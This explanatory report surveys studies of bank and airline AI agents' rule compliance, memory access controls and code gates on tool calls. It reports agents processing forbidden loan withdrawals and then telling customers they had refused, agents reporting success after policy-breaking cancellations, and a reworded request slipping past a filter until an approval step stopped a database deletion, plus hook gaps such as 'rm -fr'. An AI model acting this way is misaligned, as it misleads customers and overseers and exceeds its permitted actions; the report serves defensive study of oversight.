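Many of the 39 scenarios sit close to a rule's boundary. One customer wants to withdraw from a loan 15 days after signing it, when the limit is 14. Another asks for two refunds that together exceed the fee limit. Huyut worded each scenario in two ways and ran each version with and without pressure from an impatient customer, which gives 156 cases. The customer always sends a scripted second message, which asks for an exception if the agent should have refused the request.

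Each model handled every case under five harnesses, for 3,120 episodes in total:

- **Fixed workflow:** ordinary code looks up everything relevant in advance, and the model replies once with a list of actions and a message.
- **Tool loop:** the model calls one tool at a time, with the whole manual in its prompt.
- **Search only:** the same loop without the manual in the prompt. A search tool returns the two sections that best match the model's keywords.
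- **Long memory:** the tool loop plus 80 harmless entries of customer history, 2,362 words in all.
- **Reviewer:** the tool loop plus a second copy of the same model, which approves or blocks every message and every action that would change something.

A program scored each episode from the actions the agent executed and the messages it sent. An episode counts as correct if it contains neither a violation nor an over-refusal. The bank's tools never reject a call, so only the reviewer can stop a forbidden action.

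The error rates don't show how often a real bank's assistant would break rules. In a first pilot, the agents got at least 97 percent of cases right under every harness, so Huyut made the tasks harder before the main run.

### Small average differences, larger ones for some models

| Share of episodes | Fixed workflow | Tool loop | Search only | Long memory | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, correct | 88.5% | 84.6% | 89.7% | 85.9% | 92.9% |
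| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, correct | 88.5% | 88.5% | 87.8% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, correct | 91.7% | 89.7% | 82.1% | 88.5% | 93.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B, correct | 93.6% | 92.3% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 92.3% |
| All models, correct | 90.5% | 88.8% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 92.1% |
| All models, with a violation | 7.4% | 9.6% | 11.5% | 11.1% | 6.4% |

Averaged over the models, compliance differs by less than 5 points between the best and worst harnesses. For Qwen, the gap is 11.5 points. Qwen is the most compliant of the four models with a reviewer and the least compliant with search only. The harness made a clear difference for Qwen (p < 0.001, where p is the probability of differences at least this large if the harness had no effect) and no detectable difference for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (p = 0.92).

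These results don't quite establish that the harness matters more for some models than for others, because the direct test gave p = 0.07. The 11.5-point gap probably also overstates the true difference, because it compares the highest and lowest of five uncertain results. Qwen's 95 percent confidence intervals are 75 to 87 percent correct with search and 89 to 96 percent with the reviewer.

Huyut chose four moderately sized models that a bank could run on its own premises and tested them with reasoning switched off. Stronger models might respond differently to the same harnesses.

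### Search only

Agents broke a rule in 9.6 percent of episodes with the manual in the prompt and 11.5 percent with search only, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10). The search found a relevant section in 513 of the 624 episodes. Agents broke a rule in 10.3 percent of these and in 17.1 percent of the other 111 (p = 0.05). Not seeing the rule probably explains part of this gap, though cases where a keyword search fails may also be harder in other ways.

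Better search would have prevented only a few of the 72 violations. About 53 of them happened even though the agent had received a relevant section. If the 10.3 percent violation rate for episodes with a relevant section had applied to all 624 episodes, there would still have been about 64 violations.

The effect of search varied by rule. The manual requires the assistant to refer customers in financial difficulty to a specialist team and offer them no new credit. Agents handled all of these cases correctly with the manual in the prompt, but only 84 percent with search. For cases about access by spouses and other third parties, the share handled correctly rose from 85 percent with the manual in the prompt to 100 percent with search.

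### A long, harmless memory

Adding the customer history raised the violation rate from 9.6 to 11.1 percent. Among pairs of episodes with the same model and case, 11 had a violation only with the history and 2 had one only without it. If the history made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2 percent of the time (p = 0.02). This calculation treats the 13 pairs as independent, but some may be versions of the same scenario.

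The number of correct episodes fell only from 554 to 552. The published percentages imply that episodes with an over-refusal but no violation fell from 10 to 3, so the history seems to have changed the kind of error more than the number.

The agents could complete every case without the history, so the experiment measures possible harm from memory but none of its benefits. It also can't show whether any effect comes from the content of the entries or from the extra length, because no harness added 2,362 words of other text.

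### A reviewer running on the same model

The reviewer reduced violations from 9.6 to 6.4 percent (p < 0.001), the largest improvement over the plain tool loop. Huyut had also predicted more over-refusals, but these went from 1.6 to 1.4 percent. The reviewer blocked at least one proposed action in 14.1 percent of episodes, and the harness used about 1.8 times as many input tokens. The benefit varied by model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score rose by 8.3 points, while Gemma's stayed the same.

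With the reviewer, correct handling of fee refunds rose from 88 to 96 percent, and of unauthorised payments from 69 to 88 percent. Correct handling of loan withdrawals stayed at 67 percent, possibly because the reviewer made the same mistake as the agent when counting days.

### Counting days

Customers may withdraw from a loan within 14 days, counting from the day after they sign. Agents got only 67 to 71 percent of these cases right with every harness. In 154 episodes, more than half of the 287 with any violation, they processed a withdrawal that the manual forbids. Not all of these were counting errors, because the manual also excludes mortgages from withdrawal. Agents had similar trouble with a 13-month limit on claims for unauthorised payments.

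None of the harnesses gave the model a way to calculate dates reliably, and with reasoning off, the model had little opportunity to work them out before acting. Huyut recommends using ordinary code for rules that require calculation, including limits on a running total.

Agents were at least 93 percent correct on seven of the 11 rule families in every harness except search only, so the comparison between harnesses depends heavily on a few difficult rules. Agents always verified the customer's identity when they should have, whereas Claude Haiku 4.5 often failed to do so in Lim and colleagues' τ-Banking tests.

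### Messages that deny what the agent did

In 26 percent of the episodes with a violation, the agent took an action and then told the customer that it hadn't. Typically, it processed a late loan withdrawal, the customer asked for an exception, and the agent replied that it couldn't process the withdrawal because the period had expired. Anyone who read only the conversation would think the agent had correctly refused.

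This was most common in the fixed workflow, at 41 percent of violations. In that workflow, the model lists its actions and then writes its message, all in a single reply. In several episodes, it corrected its date calculation halfway through the message, after it had already listed the withdrawal. These cases look more like late corrections than attempts to hide something.

The 26 percent is approximate because two of the four models tested also labelled the messages. Huyut labelled 100 episodes without seeing the models' labels and mostly agreed with them. The scripted second message is also worded as if the agent had refused, which may prompt a denial. Agents made the opposite error, claiming to have completed an action that never happened, in only about 0.1 percent of episodes.

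### What testing one addition at a time leaves out

Huyut added search, memory and review to the tool loop separately. This one-factor design can show what each addition does alone, but none of the harnesses combines search-only policy with a long memory, and many real agents have both. Adding the two separate effects together would give the correct combined effect only if neither changes the other.

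When one component's effect depends on whether another is present, the two have an *interaction*. The violation rates in this table are invented to show what one would look like:

| Invented violation rates | No memory | Long memory |
|---|---|---|
| Manual in the prompt | 10% | 11% |
| Search only | 12% | 20% |

Search alone adds 2 points and memory alone adds 1, so if the effects simply added up, the rate with both would be 13 percent. The invented result is 20 percent, so the interaction is 7 points. This might happen if the agent treated a note about an old refund as the answer and didn't search for the current limit. With the manual in the prompt, the agent would see the limit anyway.

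*MMLA* (2026), a proposal for AI systems that learn through memory, gives the general formula:

interaction = Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ − Y₀₁ + Y₀₀

Y is the outcome, and the two digits show whether each component is present (1) or absent (0). In this example, the interaction is 20 − 12 − 11 + 10 = 7. Whether the components interact can depend on the scale. If each of two components doubles a 10 percent violation rate and together they quadruple it, there is no interaction on a ratio scale, but there is an interaction of 10 percentage points on a difference scale.

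*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) describes another way effects can overlap, in which planning prevents errors that a later check would have caught. One component can also depend on another, as the gate depended on memory in Medda and Gong's simulated care service. Jarmak (2026) reviewed 164 scholarly works in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* and found that improvements in one part of an agent system often fail to improve its final results.

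A *factorial* design measures interactions by running every combination of components. Three components that can each be on or off have eight combinations, and Huyut ran four of them. Running all eight would take 4,992 episodes, and each further component would double that number.

Interactions are also harder to measure than single effects, because the estimate combines four uncertain rates instead of two. With 624 independent episodes per combination and violation rates around 11 percent, the standard error of an interaction would be about 2.5 percentage points, so an interaction smaller than about 5 points could easily go unnoticed.

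### Has anyone tested the combination?

No published experiment seems to have measured how policy retrieval and long-term memory affect compliance, both separately and together. *RPMS* (Yuan, Yuan and Xie, 2026) comes closest. It tested retrieved rules and memories of past tasks, separately and together, on 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation. But its rules describe how the simulated world works, such as having to stand at the microwave to heat food, and an action that breaks one fails. The study measured task success rather than compliance with a policy.

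The small model Llama 3.1 8B had a success rate of 35.8 percent with neither rules nor memory. Rules alone added 14.9 points and the full system added 23.9, so memory contributed 9 points when the rules were also present. Without the rules, memory lowered success on some types of task. The effect of memory depends on the rules partly by design, because the full system discards memories that contradict a rule.

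In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components (planning, tools, working memory, structured reasoning and self-reflection) on general-knowledge and maths questions. On the general-knowledge questions, a formula that gave each component a fixed effect predicted results better than one that added a term for every pair. This suggests that interactions between components were modest, though 32 average scores are too few to estimate all ten pairwise interactions well.

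The same component could help one model and hurt another. Adding self-reflection to tools lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score and raised the 70B version's by the same amount, though with only one run of each. *Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) also finds that the gain from memory depends on the model.

Other factorial studies vary different factors. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) crosses three ways of storing memories with three ways of retrieving them, and *The Compliance Trap* (2026) examines when agents act on memories that conflict with the task.

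### Does the harness matter more than the model?

Two studies seem to disagree about how much the harness matters. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) ran 60,112 evaluations of six models, asked directly or through three scaffolds (another word for harnesses). It found that the scaffold explained 0.5 percent of the variation in measured safety, compared with 15.1 percent for the choice of benchmark. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the harness produced 7.8 times as much variance in coding scores as changing the model.

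A factor that accounts for a small share of variance can still matter in practice. Gringras calculated that share over individual safe or unsafe answers, which vary widely for other reasons. In a similar calculation on the pooled bank results, the harness accounts for only about 0.3 percent of the variance, even though the reviewer removed a third of the violations.

Averages can also hide opposite effects on different models. One scaffold in the Gringras study splits a question into parts and sends each to a separate model call. On questions that test whether a model simply agrees with the user, this scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The test for whether scaffold effects differ between models was highly significant, unlike the one in the bank experiment.

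However, the splitting often left the multiple-choice options out of the parts, so some of that scaffold's effect probably came from how the test measured safety. The study also used question-answering benchmarks, without document retrieval or long-term memory.

The ratio of 7.8 depends on which models and harnesses Zhang and colleagues chose to compare. They picked three models with similar coding scores and three harnesses that ranged from minimal to elaborate, which makes the differences between models small and those between harnesses large. Applying their calculation to the bank results gives a ratio of about 1.1, so the choice of harness mattered roughly as much there as the choice among the four models.

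Both studies support testing a model together with the harness it will use. Zhang and colleagues propose testing at least two models under at least two harnesses, with everything else held constant. In their test of three models and three harnesses, changing the harness reversed the ranking of two models in six of nine comparisons.

### Does a longer history make agents safer?

Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) found in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* that agents became safer after doing ordinary tasks, which seems to contradict the bank result. They asked seven open models to do something harmful, such as commit financial fraud, either at the start of a session or after up to 20 ordinary tasks. Safe behaviour increased by 9 to 52 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B acted safely in 6 percent of cases at the start, 39 percent after one task and 58 percent after 20.

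Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, found the opposite for stored memories. They gave simulated office assistants up to about 4,000 past interactions and repeatedly tested them with the same requests. Violations caused by memory, such as including one patient's details in a reply to another, generally increased as the assistants stored more of the history.

| Study | What came earlier | What the agent then received | Effect |
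|---|---|---|---|
| Huyut | 80 notes about the customer | An ordinary request covered by the bank's rules | Slightly more violations |
| Sun and colleagues | Up to 20 tasks in the same session | A harmful request | Safer behaviour |
| Al-Tawaha and colleagues | Stored records from many separate tasks | An ordinary request that might bring up unsuitable information | More violations |

These results can all be true. Sun and colleagues suggest that a few ordinary tasks bring out models' existing caution about harmful requests. But such tasks don't teach an agent a bank's own rules or add another customer's private details to its memory.

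Some memory designs in the study by Al-Tawaha and colleagues reached rates of 30 to 50 percent, but on requests that had already caused at least one design to fail, so these rates are also not estimates of everyday risk. The study's measure counts cases where the agent was safe without memory and unsafe with it, but not cases where memory prevented a violation. It can therefore show harm growing as memory accumulates, but not whether memory does more harm than good.

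Designs that searched widely through old records had the steepest increases, while one that favoured recent messages showed little change. The harness also mattered in a separate test of 20 routine software tasks in which agents could expose passwords or other credentials. GPT-5.4 exposed credentials in at most 10 percent of the tasks on OpenClaw but in up to 30 percent on a similar platform called SecLaw.

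## Can an agent be stopped from using memories it should not use?

Software can stop an agent from using a memory by keeping it out of the model's prompt. This works well when the software knows whose memory it is and who is asking. It works less well for outdated or false memories, because the software then has to judge the memory's content as well as check who owns it.

### Why the closest match may be off limits

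An ordinary memory search ranks entries by how closely they match the request. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Right Memory in the Wrong Context*, distinguish this *relevance* from *admissibility*, which means that the agent may use the memory for this particular request. Suppose a customer asks the bank's assistant to refund a 30-euro card fee. All of these memories could match the request closely:

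| Problem | Memory that the search returns | What a filter would have to know |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | A fraud investigator's note on this customer's refund requests | Who may read the note |
| Deleted | The fee came from a payment to a clinic, which the customer asked the bank to forget | That the request covers this note |
| Outdated | The refund limit is 100 euros | That the bank has since lowered it to 50 |
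| From another context | This customer can get up to 200 euros back | That this applies only to the customer's business account |
| False | A manager has approved a full refund | That only the customer said so |

A similarity score contains none of the information in the right-hand column. Whether a memory is admissible can also depend on the question. For example, the old limit is the wrong answer to "How much can I get back?", but the agent needs it to answer "Has the limit changed since last year?"

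For each pair of memory and request, Wang and colleagues therefore check whether the memory belongs to the right person, whether policy allows its use, and whether it fits the time the question is about. Each check gives "yes", "no" or "unknown". A single "no" rules the memory out. If no check gives "no" but at least one gives "unknown", the case stays unresolved and doesn't count as permission.

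### When several people share one memory

*GateMem* (2026) tests agents whose memory serves many people at once. It has 91 simulated histories in medical, office, education and household settings, with about 13 people in each. In a medical history, for example, a relative may learn appointment times but not test results. People also correct facts, change permissions and ask the agent to forget things. Across the histories, people ask the agent 2,218 questions, and each time it has the asker's identity and the access rules.

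The benchmark reports three rates, with GPT-4o as the judge. *Usefulness* is the share of legitimate questions that the agent answers fully. An *access violation* means that the agent reveals protected information or fails to refuse a forbidden request. A *forgetting failure* means that it reveals or confirms deleted information, or doesn't reply that it has no such memory. These are the results for GPT-5.4, averaged over the four settings:

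| What the agent uses | Usefulness | Access violations | Forgetting failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the prompt | 85% | 18% | 7% |
| Plain retrieval | 56% | 22% | 15% |
| Policy-aware retrieval | 44% | 14% | 10% |
| A-MEM, a memory system | 57% | 23% | 17% |
| Mem0, a memory system | 33% | 16% | 11% |
| ReMem-I, a memory system | 41% | 21% | 16% |

Policy-aware retrieval adds the access rules and the requester's identity to the search. It reduced access violations by about a third compared with plain retrieval, but the agent also answered fewer legitimate questions. In one case, the agent told a pharmacist who was entitled to see a patient's medication list that they had no access to it. In the office setting, however, violations fell from 30 to 20 percent and usefulness rose slightly.

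Giving the model the full history worked best overall, probably because the prompt then included both a fact and the later request to forget it, while a search may return only the fact. But each history was only about 5,000 tokens long, and a bank's memory of its customers would never fit in a prompt. This method also relies on the model not to use forbidden information it has been given. With the full history, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small older model, answered 88 percent of legitimate office questions but committed a violation on 69 percent of the forbidden ones.

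Indirect questions caused many of the failures. In one case, a family member asked whether a patient's chart was for dermatology or for sexually transmitted infections. The agent using A-MEM labelled its answer as redacted, but still confirmed that the chart was for sexually transmitted infections. A bank customer could similarly ask whether a relative's refund was "the one for the clinic".

Telling the model who is asking doesn't make it check whether that person has permission. In *MemArena* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B disclosed information in 94 to 98 percent of the cases where it should have refused. Telling it the person's name and relationship to the owner made no real difference.

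### Who may write, and what the store records

*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) describes MemClaw, a memory service that puts such checks in ordinary software. An organisation that uses MemClaw is a *tenant*, and a group of its agents is a *fleet*. The bank might have one fleet for customer service and another for fraud.

Each memory records who wrote it, who may see it (one agent, a fleet, the whole tenant or a restricted group), when it was written, whether it is still current, and which memories it came from or replaced. A search then has five steps:

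1. Find memories similar to the request.
2. Remove those that the requesting agent may not see.
3. Resolve conflicts between older and newer versions.
4. Attach the source of each memory.
5. Rank the remaining memories and return them.

Control starts when an agent writes a memory. MemClaw takes the agent's identity from its access key and discards any identity the agent supplies, so a customer-service agent can't pose as a fraud investigator. A trust level from 0 to 3 determines whether the agent may write, and whether it may read or write outside its own fleet.

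A writer with permission to add memories can still record something false. If a customer claims that a manager approved a refund, a model summarising the conversation may record the approval as fact. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) tests a filter that keeps a record of a permission only if every source the record cites is valid and comes from someone allowed to grant that permission. The filter would reject the customer's claim, but it would also reject a real approval whose source is missing.

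*SAFE-Mem* (2026) instead gives each memory a level of authority and compares it with the intended use. For example, the agent may report what a web page claims but may not treat the claim as the user's own preference. A language model determines the intended use from the request, so an error at this step could give a low-authority source too much influence.

Margalit and colleagues tested whether MemClaw could trace a memory to its origin. They wrote 50 chains of four linked memories, and the service reconstructed all 50 and identified the correct writers. Their test program supplied the links, so the result shows that the service preserves links, not that an agent would record the right ones.

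### Filtering before the search, and after it

The five steps remove other customers' memories only after the search has picked the 20 closest matches. If all 20 belong to other customers, nothing is left, even if the right memory ranked 21st. Filtering by identity before the search avoids this problem.

*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026) labels each memory with its *audience*, the people present when the agent recorded it. The agent may see a memory only if everyone in the current conversation is in its audience. Suppose Anna's personal assistant has one memory from a private chat with her and another from a chat with her and her husband Ben. In a later conversation with Ben, it can see only the second. The audience of a summary that mixes the two is only the people in both audiences, here Anna, so the assistant can't see it when Ben is present. If the software can't tell who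 is present, it allows only public memories.

Liu tested this filter on 10,000 simulated histories. None of the 200,000 prompts Liu checked contained a forbidden memory, compared with 82 percent of prompts when search ran without the filter. The filter also raised the share of needed memories found in the top five results by 30 percentage points, because other people's memories no longer took up places. The guarantee holds only if the messaging service identifies people correctly and every route into the prompt goes through the check.

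Wang and colleagues found a similar benefit on 3,767 questions from two public benchmarks. Restricting the search to the right person's records had these effects:

| Search | Needed records found in the top 20 | Records from the wrong person | Comparisons per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| All records | 43.2% | 8.4% | 90,122 |
| The right person's records only | 53.3% | 0% | 1,551 |

Searching all the records, taking the top 500 and then filtering them found almost as many needed records (53.1 percent), but it required all 90,122 comparisons. The benchmarks favour filtering before the search because every needed record was under the right person's name. If labels are wrong, the filter can hide a memory the agent needs. Its advantage first became unreliable when Wang and colleagues corrupted 20 percent of the labels by removing them, swapping them or changing them to wrongly deny access.

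The researchers also had a model check the retrieved memories using only their text. GPT-5.6 Sol caught 23 percent of the inadmissible memories and wrongly removed 6 percent of the needed ones. Gemini 3.6 Flash caught 5 percent and wrongly removed 2 percent. With losses of needed memories limited to 1 percent, Sol caught no inadmissible memories, and no Gemini setting met the limit. This is unsurprising, because a note that says "refunded the card fee" looks the same whichever customer it belongs to.

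A model that reads a forbidden memory won't necessarily disclose it. In 16 constructed scenarios, showing models relevant but inadmissible memories caused no additional disclosures by Sol or Gemini, but raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's disclosure rate by 16 percentage points. This difference between models doesn't matter if the system filters out inadmissible memories before the model reads them.

A filter has to cover every way an agent can read a memory, and MemClaw's did not. Its direct-read function, which fetches a memory by its ID, checked only that the agent belonged to the right tenant. An agent with a low trust level could therefore read another fleet's memory if it had the ID. The operator fixed this during the study. In a new test, all 36 forbidden reads failed and all 36 permitted reads across fleets succeeded.

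MemClaw's search also returned secrets in 72 of 164 attempts (44 percent) where the searching agent was not allowed to see them. These searches used a key for the whole tenant, so agents with their own keys might see less. In a separate test, agents outside a fleet found none of its facts in 80 searches, so a bank that ran only that test would have missed these leaks.

Margalit and colleagues built both the service and the test, used a single tenant, and did not compare the service with any other system. They published the failures, which makes the results more credible, but an outside test would be better evidence.

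### Replacing old versions

MemClaw can store a fact as a subject, a property and a value, such as "personal accounts, refund limit, 100 euros". If an agent later writes the same subject and property with a value of 50 euros, MemClaw marks the older memory as outdated. It did this in all 90 cases where the store accepted both versions, usually within about six seconds.

The store often didn't accept both. It checks for duplicates before contradictions by comparing the wording, and "the limit is 100 euros" is almost identical to "the limit is 50 euros". The duplicate check rejected 206 of 400 writes, although some of these were real duplicates that the test program had produced by accident. If a bank lowered its limit, the store could discard the new limit and keep the old one. Margalit and colleagues suggest checking for contradictions first, or letting facts stored in this structured form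 be more similar before the check rejects them as duplicates.

### Deleting what the model derived

If a customer asks the bank to forget a message, deleting the message may leave its content in summaries, extracted facts, search indexes and backups. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that many systems only rank old memories lower, so the right question can still retrieve them. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) counts a deletion as correct only if it also removes everything the model derived from the message, which requires a record of where each derived item came from.

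Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, found that one version of Mem0 copies the text of a deleted memory into a history table. Their system, Linera, encrypts every memory. To compute a summary's key, the software needs the keys of everything the model saw when it wrote the summary. Destroying the key of an original message therefore makes the summary unreadable too, including any backup copies, without the software having to find them.

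Linera was tested against a hypothetical thief who steals all the files and current keys after the deletion. The thief recovered none of the 71 forgotten secrets with Linera, compared with 70 with ordinary deletion. Giving each memory its own independent key still left 67 recoverable, because the summaries remained readable.

The cost is that Linera also erases memories that had nothing to do with the secret, if the model happened to see the secret while writing them. When a memory draws on f messages and users delete a random share p of all messages, the chance of losing that memory is about

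1 − (1 − p)^f

If p is 1 percent, this is about 4 percent for a note based on four messages and 63 percent for a summary based on 100. In the experiment, deleting 1 percent of messages erased 3.8 percent of derived memories when the model wrote notes from four messages at a time, and 73 percent when it summarised whole sessions. The system can rewrite lost summaries from the surviving messages, but this takes more model calls.

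Making the bank's assistant forget the payment to the clinic could also erase the summary showing that it has already refunded 30 euros. This is another reason to take the refund total from the payment records. Linera also can't remove a secret that the customer repeated in another message, or one that somebody has already copied out of the system.

### Memories that contradict each other

An admissible memory can still be wrong. *MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six memory systems on three kinds of conflict. In a *dynamic* conflict, a fact changes, as when someone moves house. In a *static* conflict, a later statement contradicts something that can't have changed, such as a birthplace. In a *conditional* conflict, both memories are true under different conditions, such as drinking coffee in the morning and milk in the evening.

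The test used 12 simulated users, each with about 52 sessions and 124 questions. These are the shares of correct answers for three of the six systems:

| System | Dynamic | Static | Conditional | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 37.9% | 43.8% | 84.5% | 55.4% |
| LangMem | 49.7% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 28.2% |
| Memobase | 40.6% | 41.7% | 24.3% | 35.5% |

MemOS had the best average and the best score on static conflicts, 43.8 percent. LangMem was the best at real updates but poor at the other two kinds. A system that always trusts the newest statement would show the same pattern, since that rule works for a new address but fails for a false birthplace. To do better, a system needs to know which facts can change and who can change them. For example, the bank can lower its refund limit, but a customer can't raise it by saying so.

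Finding the right memory often wasn't enough to produce a correct answer. On dynamic conflicts, LangMem had the correct memory among its top three results 78 percent of the time but answered correctly only 50 percent of the time. Tao and colleagues recommend storing each memory's time, source and conditions, and checking these again before the model answers.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable Memory Decision Controller for LLM Agents Based on Three-Signal Complementarity*, propose such a check. Their controller decides whether the agent should use the retrieved memories or abstain, based on three signals:

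- **Relevance** is the similarity between the question and the closest memory.
- **Reliability** is s × (1 − φ)², where s is the average similarity among the relevant memories and φ is the share of pairs that contradict each other. If s is 0.8 and half of the pairs conflict, reliability falls to 0.2.
- **Task risk** comes from the question's category or from keywords, with high values for health, law and finance.

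The controller was tested on questions about common misconceptions, with both the right answers and the misconceptions in memory. The small model gemma-4-E4B gave false answers 23 percent of the time without memory and 53 percent of the time with all the memories in its prompt. The controller reduced this to 23.3 percent, so on this measure the model did no better than it did without memory.

With the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash, by contrast, the same kind of mixed memory lowered false answers from 16.0 to 4.3 percent. The controller made no real difference overall (4.7 percent), though it eliminated false answers on high-risk questions, which had been at 10.7 percent with plain retrieval. But much of the apparent accuracy came from not answering. In a comparison that also counted refusals, DeepSeek declined to answer about 88 percent of the questions with or without the controller, compared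 with 38 percent when it had no memories.

The controller's signals also fail in predictable ways. The controller detects contradictions through negations, yes/no answers and pairs of opposites, so it would probably miss the conflict between "the limit is 100 euros" and "the limit is 50 euros". Several memories that repeat the same error would look reliable because they agree. The risk signal describes the question, not the memory, so it could make a bank's assistant more likely to abstain even when the memory is correct.

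The controller chose correctly between using and rejecting memories in 61.2 percent of 3,600 recorded cases, while always making the more common choice would have been correct in 58.1 percent. On high-risk medical questions with a closely matching memory, the controller was correct in 55.6 percent of cases.

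## How can code check an action before it is carried out?

A harness can hold each tool call that the model proposes, check it with a short piece of ordinary code, and execute it only if it passes. This works for rules that a program can check using the call's arguments and the company's records. The check for the bank's 50-euro limit takes about ten lines of code.

1. The harness intercepts the call. The model has named a tool and supplied arguments, such as a refund of 30 euros, but nothing has run yet.
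2. The gate reads the facts it needs from a source that the model can't edit, such as the payment records.
3. The gate evaluates a *predicate*, a condition that is either true or false for this call and these facts.
4. The gate allows the call, blocks it and gives the model a reason, or pauses it until a person decides.

The second step determines how easily someone can fool the gate. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a gate that takes facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, never from the agent's claims. A customer's message can show what the customer wants, such as a "yes" to a proposed booking, but a bank would still have to look up what the customer is entitled to. Records can also mislead. If a rule allows payments to anyone in the customer's transaction history, an attacker might qualify by first sending the customer money.

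*Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the pause for a human decision in CUGA, IBM's open-source agent, which writes code that calls tools. Before the code runs, the harness scans it for sensitive tools and, if it finds one, waits for a person's approval. In the demonstration, a filter blocks the request "delete every contact in CRM". A reworded request gets past the filter, and the agent writes code to delete a database, but the approval step stops it. With five policies in place, one model's success rate on 26 office tasks rose from 46 to 78 percent. Shlomov and colleagues attribute the gain to request filters and better instructions, so it isn't evidence about approvals.

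### The refund limit in code

```
check_refund(conversation, amount):
    if amount is not a positive number:
        BLOCK "The amount must be above zero."
    paid = total refunds for this conversation in the payment records
    if paid is unavailable:
        ASK STAFF
    if paid + amount <= 50:
        ALLOW
    otherwise:
        BLOCK "This would exceed the 50-euro limit. Refer the fee to staff."
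```

When the customer asks for two fees of 30 euros, the first call gives 0 + 30 = 30 and goes through. The second gives 30 + 30 = 60, so the code blocks it and sends the model the reason instead of a confirmation.

The code guarantees that refunds in a conversation never total more than 50 euros, provided that the payment records are accurate and every refund goes through this gate.

An accurate total has to be up to date. If the model requests both refunds at once and the harness checks them before paying either, both checks use a total of zero and both refunds go through. The harness therefore has to finish one refund before it checks the next. A customer who starts a new conversation gets another 50 euros because the written rule allows it.

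Whoever writes a rule must decide what happens when a record it depends on is missing. Yu and colleagues distinguish rules that block a call *while* a condition holds from rules that block it *until* a condition holds. If the total is unknown, "block if the total is above 50" lets a refund through, while "allow only if the total is known and at most 50" stops it. The care-service gate that Medda and Gong tested wrongly let actions through when it had no record of a patient's consent.

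### Instruction files and hooks

Coding agents show the difference between giving a model instructions and using code to block its actions. A project's .env file often contains passwords. A developer who uses Claude Code can write "never edit the .env file" in the project's instruction file, but Anthropic warns that the model may not follow it.

The developer needs a hook to block the edit, and Anthropic's guide to hooks includes a suitable script. The harness runs the script before every call to the Edit and Write tools. The script extracts the file path from the proposed call and compares it with a list of protected names. If the path matches, the script prints a reason and exits with code 2, which cancels the edit and passes the reason to the model. Hooks can also prompt the user for approval, and if several hooks return different decisions about a call, the most restrictive one applies.

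A faulty hook may block nothing. Exit code 0 does not block the action, and any code other than 0 or 2, such as one from a crash, also lets it proceed. The example script uses a separate program called jq to read the call. If jq isn't installed, the script finds no file path and doesn't block any edits.

The script also runs only for the two tools the developer listed, so it wouldn't stop a shell command that changes the same file. Matching the text of shell commands can also miss harmful commands. Anthropic's reference page describes a hook that denies commands containing "rm -rf", which deletes a folder and everything in it, but that text match would miss "rm -fr", which does the same thing.

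### Four gates on an airline's booking system

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested hand-written gates on the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench. The airline's tools check that a call is well formed but not that the policy allows it. For example, the cancellation tool confirms that a reservation exists and then cancels it, even if the policy forbids this. No error appears, and the agent may report success.

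With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, 78 percent of failures left the database in the wrong state without any tool error. Some of these were probably not violations, since omitting a required change has the same result.

Each gate covered one rule. Reddy and colleagues counted a block as justified if the benchmark's reference solution also avoided the blocked call.

| What the gate blocks | Blocks | Justified |
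|---|---|---|
| Cancelling a reservation that isn't eligible | 161 | 161 |
| Changing a record that the agent hasn't read | 90 | 70 |
| Removing bags or charging the wrong amount for them | 42 | 2 |
| Changing the number of passengers | 9 | 9 |

Together, the gates raised the success rate from 29.6 to 42.0 percent. A repeat with different random seeds and three times as many runs gave almost the same gain, from 30.8 to 43.1 percent. The share of tasks that the agent completed in all five runs rose from 8 to 26 percent. Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks where a gate blocked something, on which success rose from 13.8 to 33.1 percent. The small rise on the other 24 tasks could be due to chance.

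Most of the benefit came from the cancellation gate. In one task, the customer gives a false booking time to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the gate succeeded in 16 of 16 runs and agents without it in at most one of 16, because the gate looks up the real time in the database. The baggage gate applied its rule consistently, but the rule was badly written, and 40 of the gate's 42 blocks were wrong.

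Gates did not help everywhere:

- In τ²-bench's retail tasks, the tools already reject many forbidden calls. Gates changed the success rate on eight tasks from 62.5 to 57.8 percent, which could be chance, though a bug also made them block some corrected requests.
- On BFCL, a general test of tool use, a gate found nothing to block in 200 tasks.
- In one airline task, the agent kept running into the same block instead of finding a permitted alternative, and failed all five runs.
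- With GPT-5.2, overall success rose from 61.2 to 71.6 percent in a single test without a repeat, but gates made three tasks worse.

Reddy and colleagues tested the gates on tasks they already had when they wrote the gates, so the benefit on new tasks may be smaller. They also didn't test whether stating the four rules more forcefully in the prompt would have worked as well.

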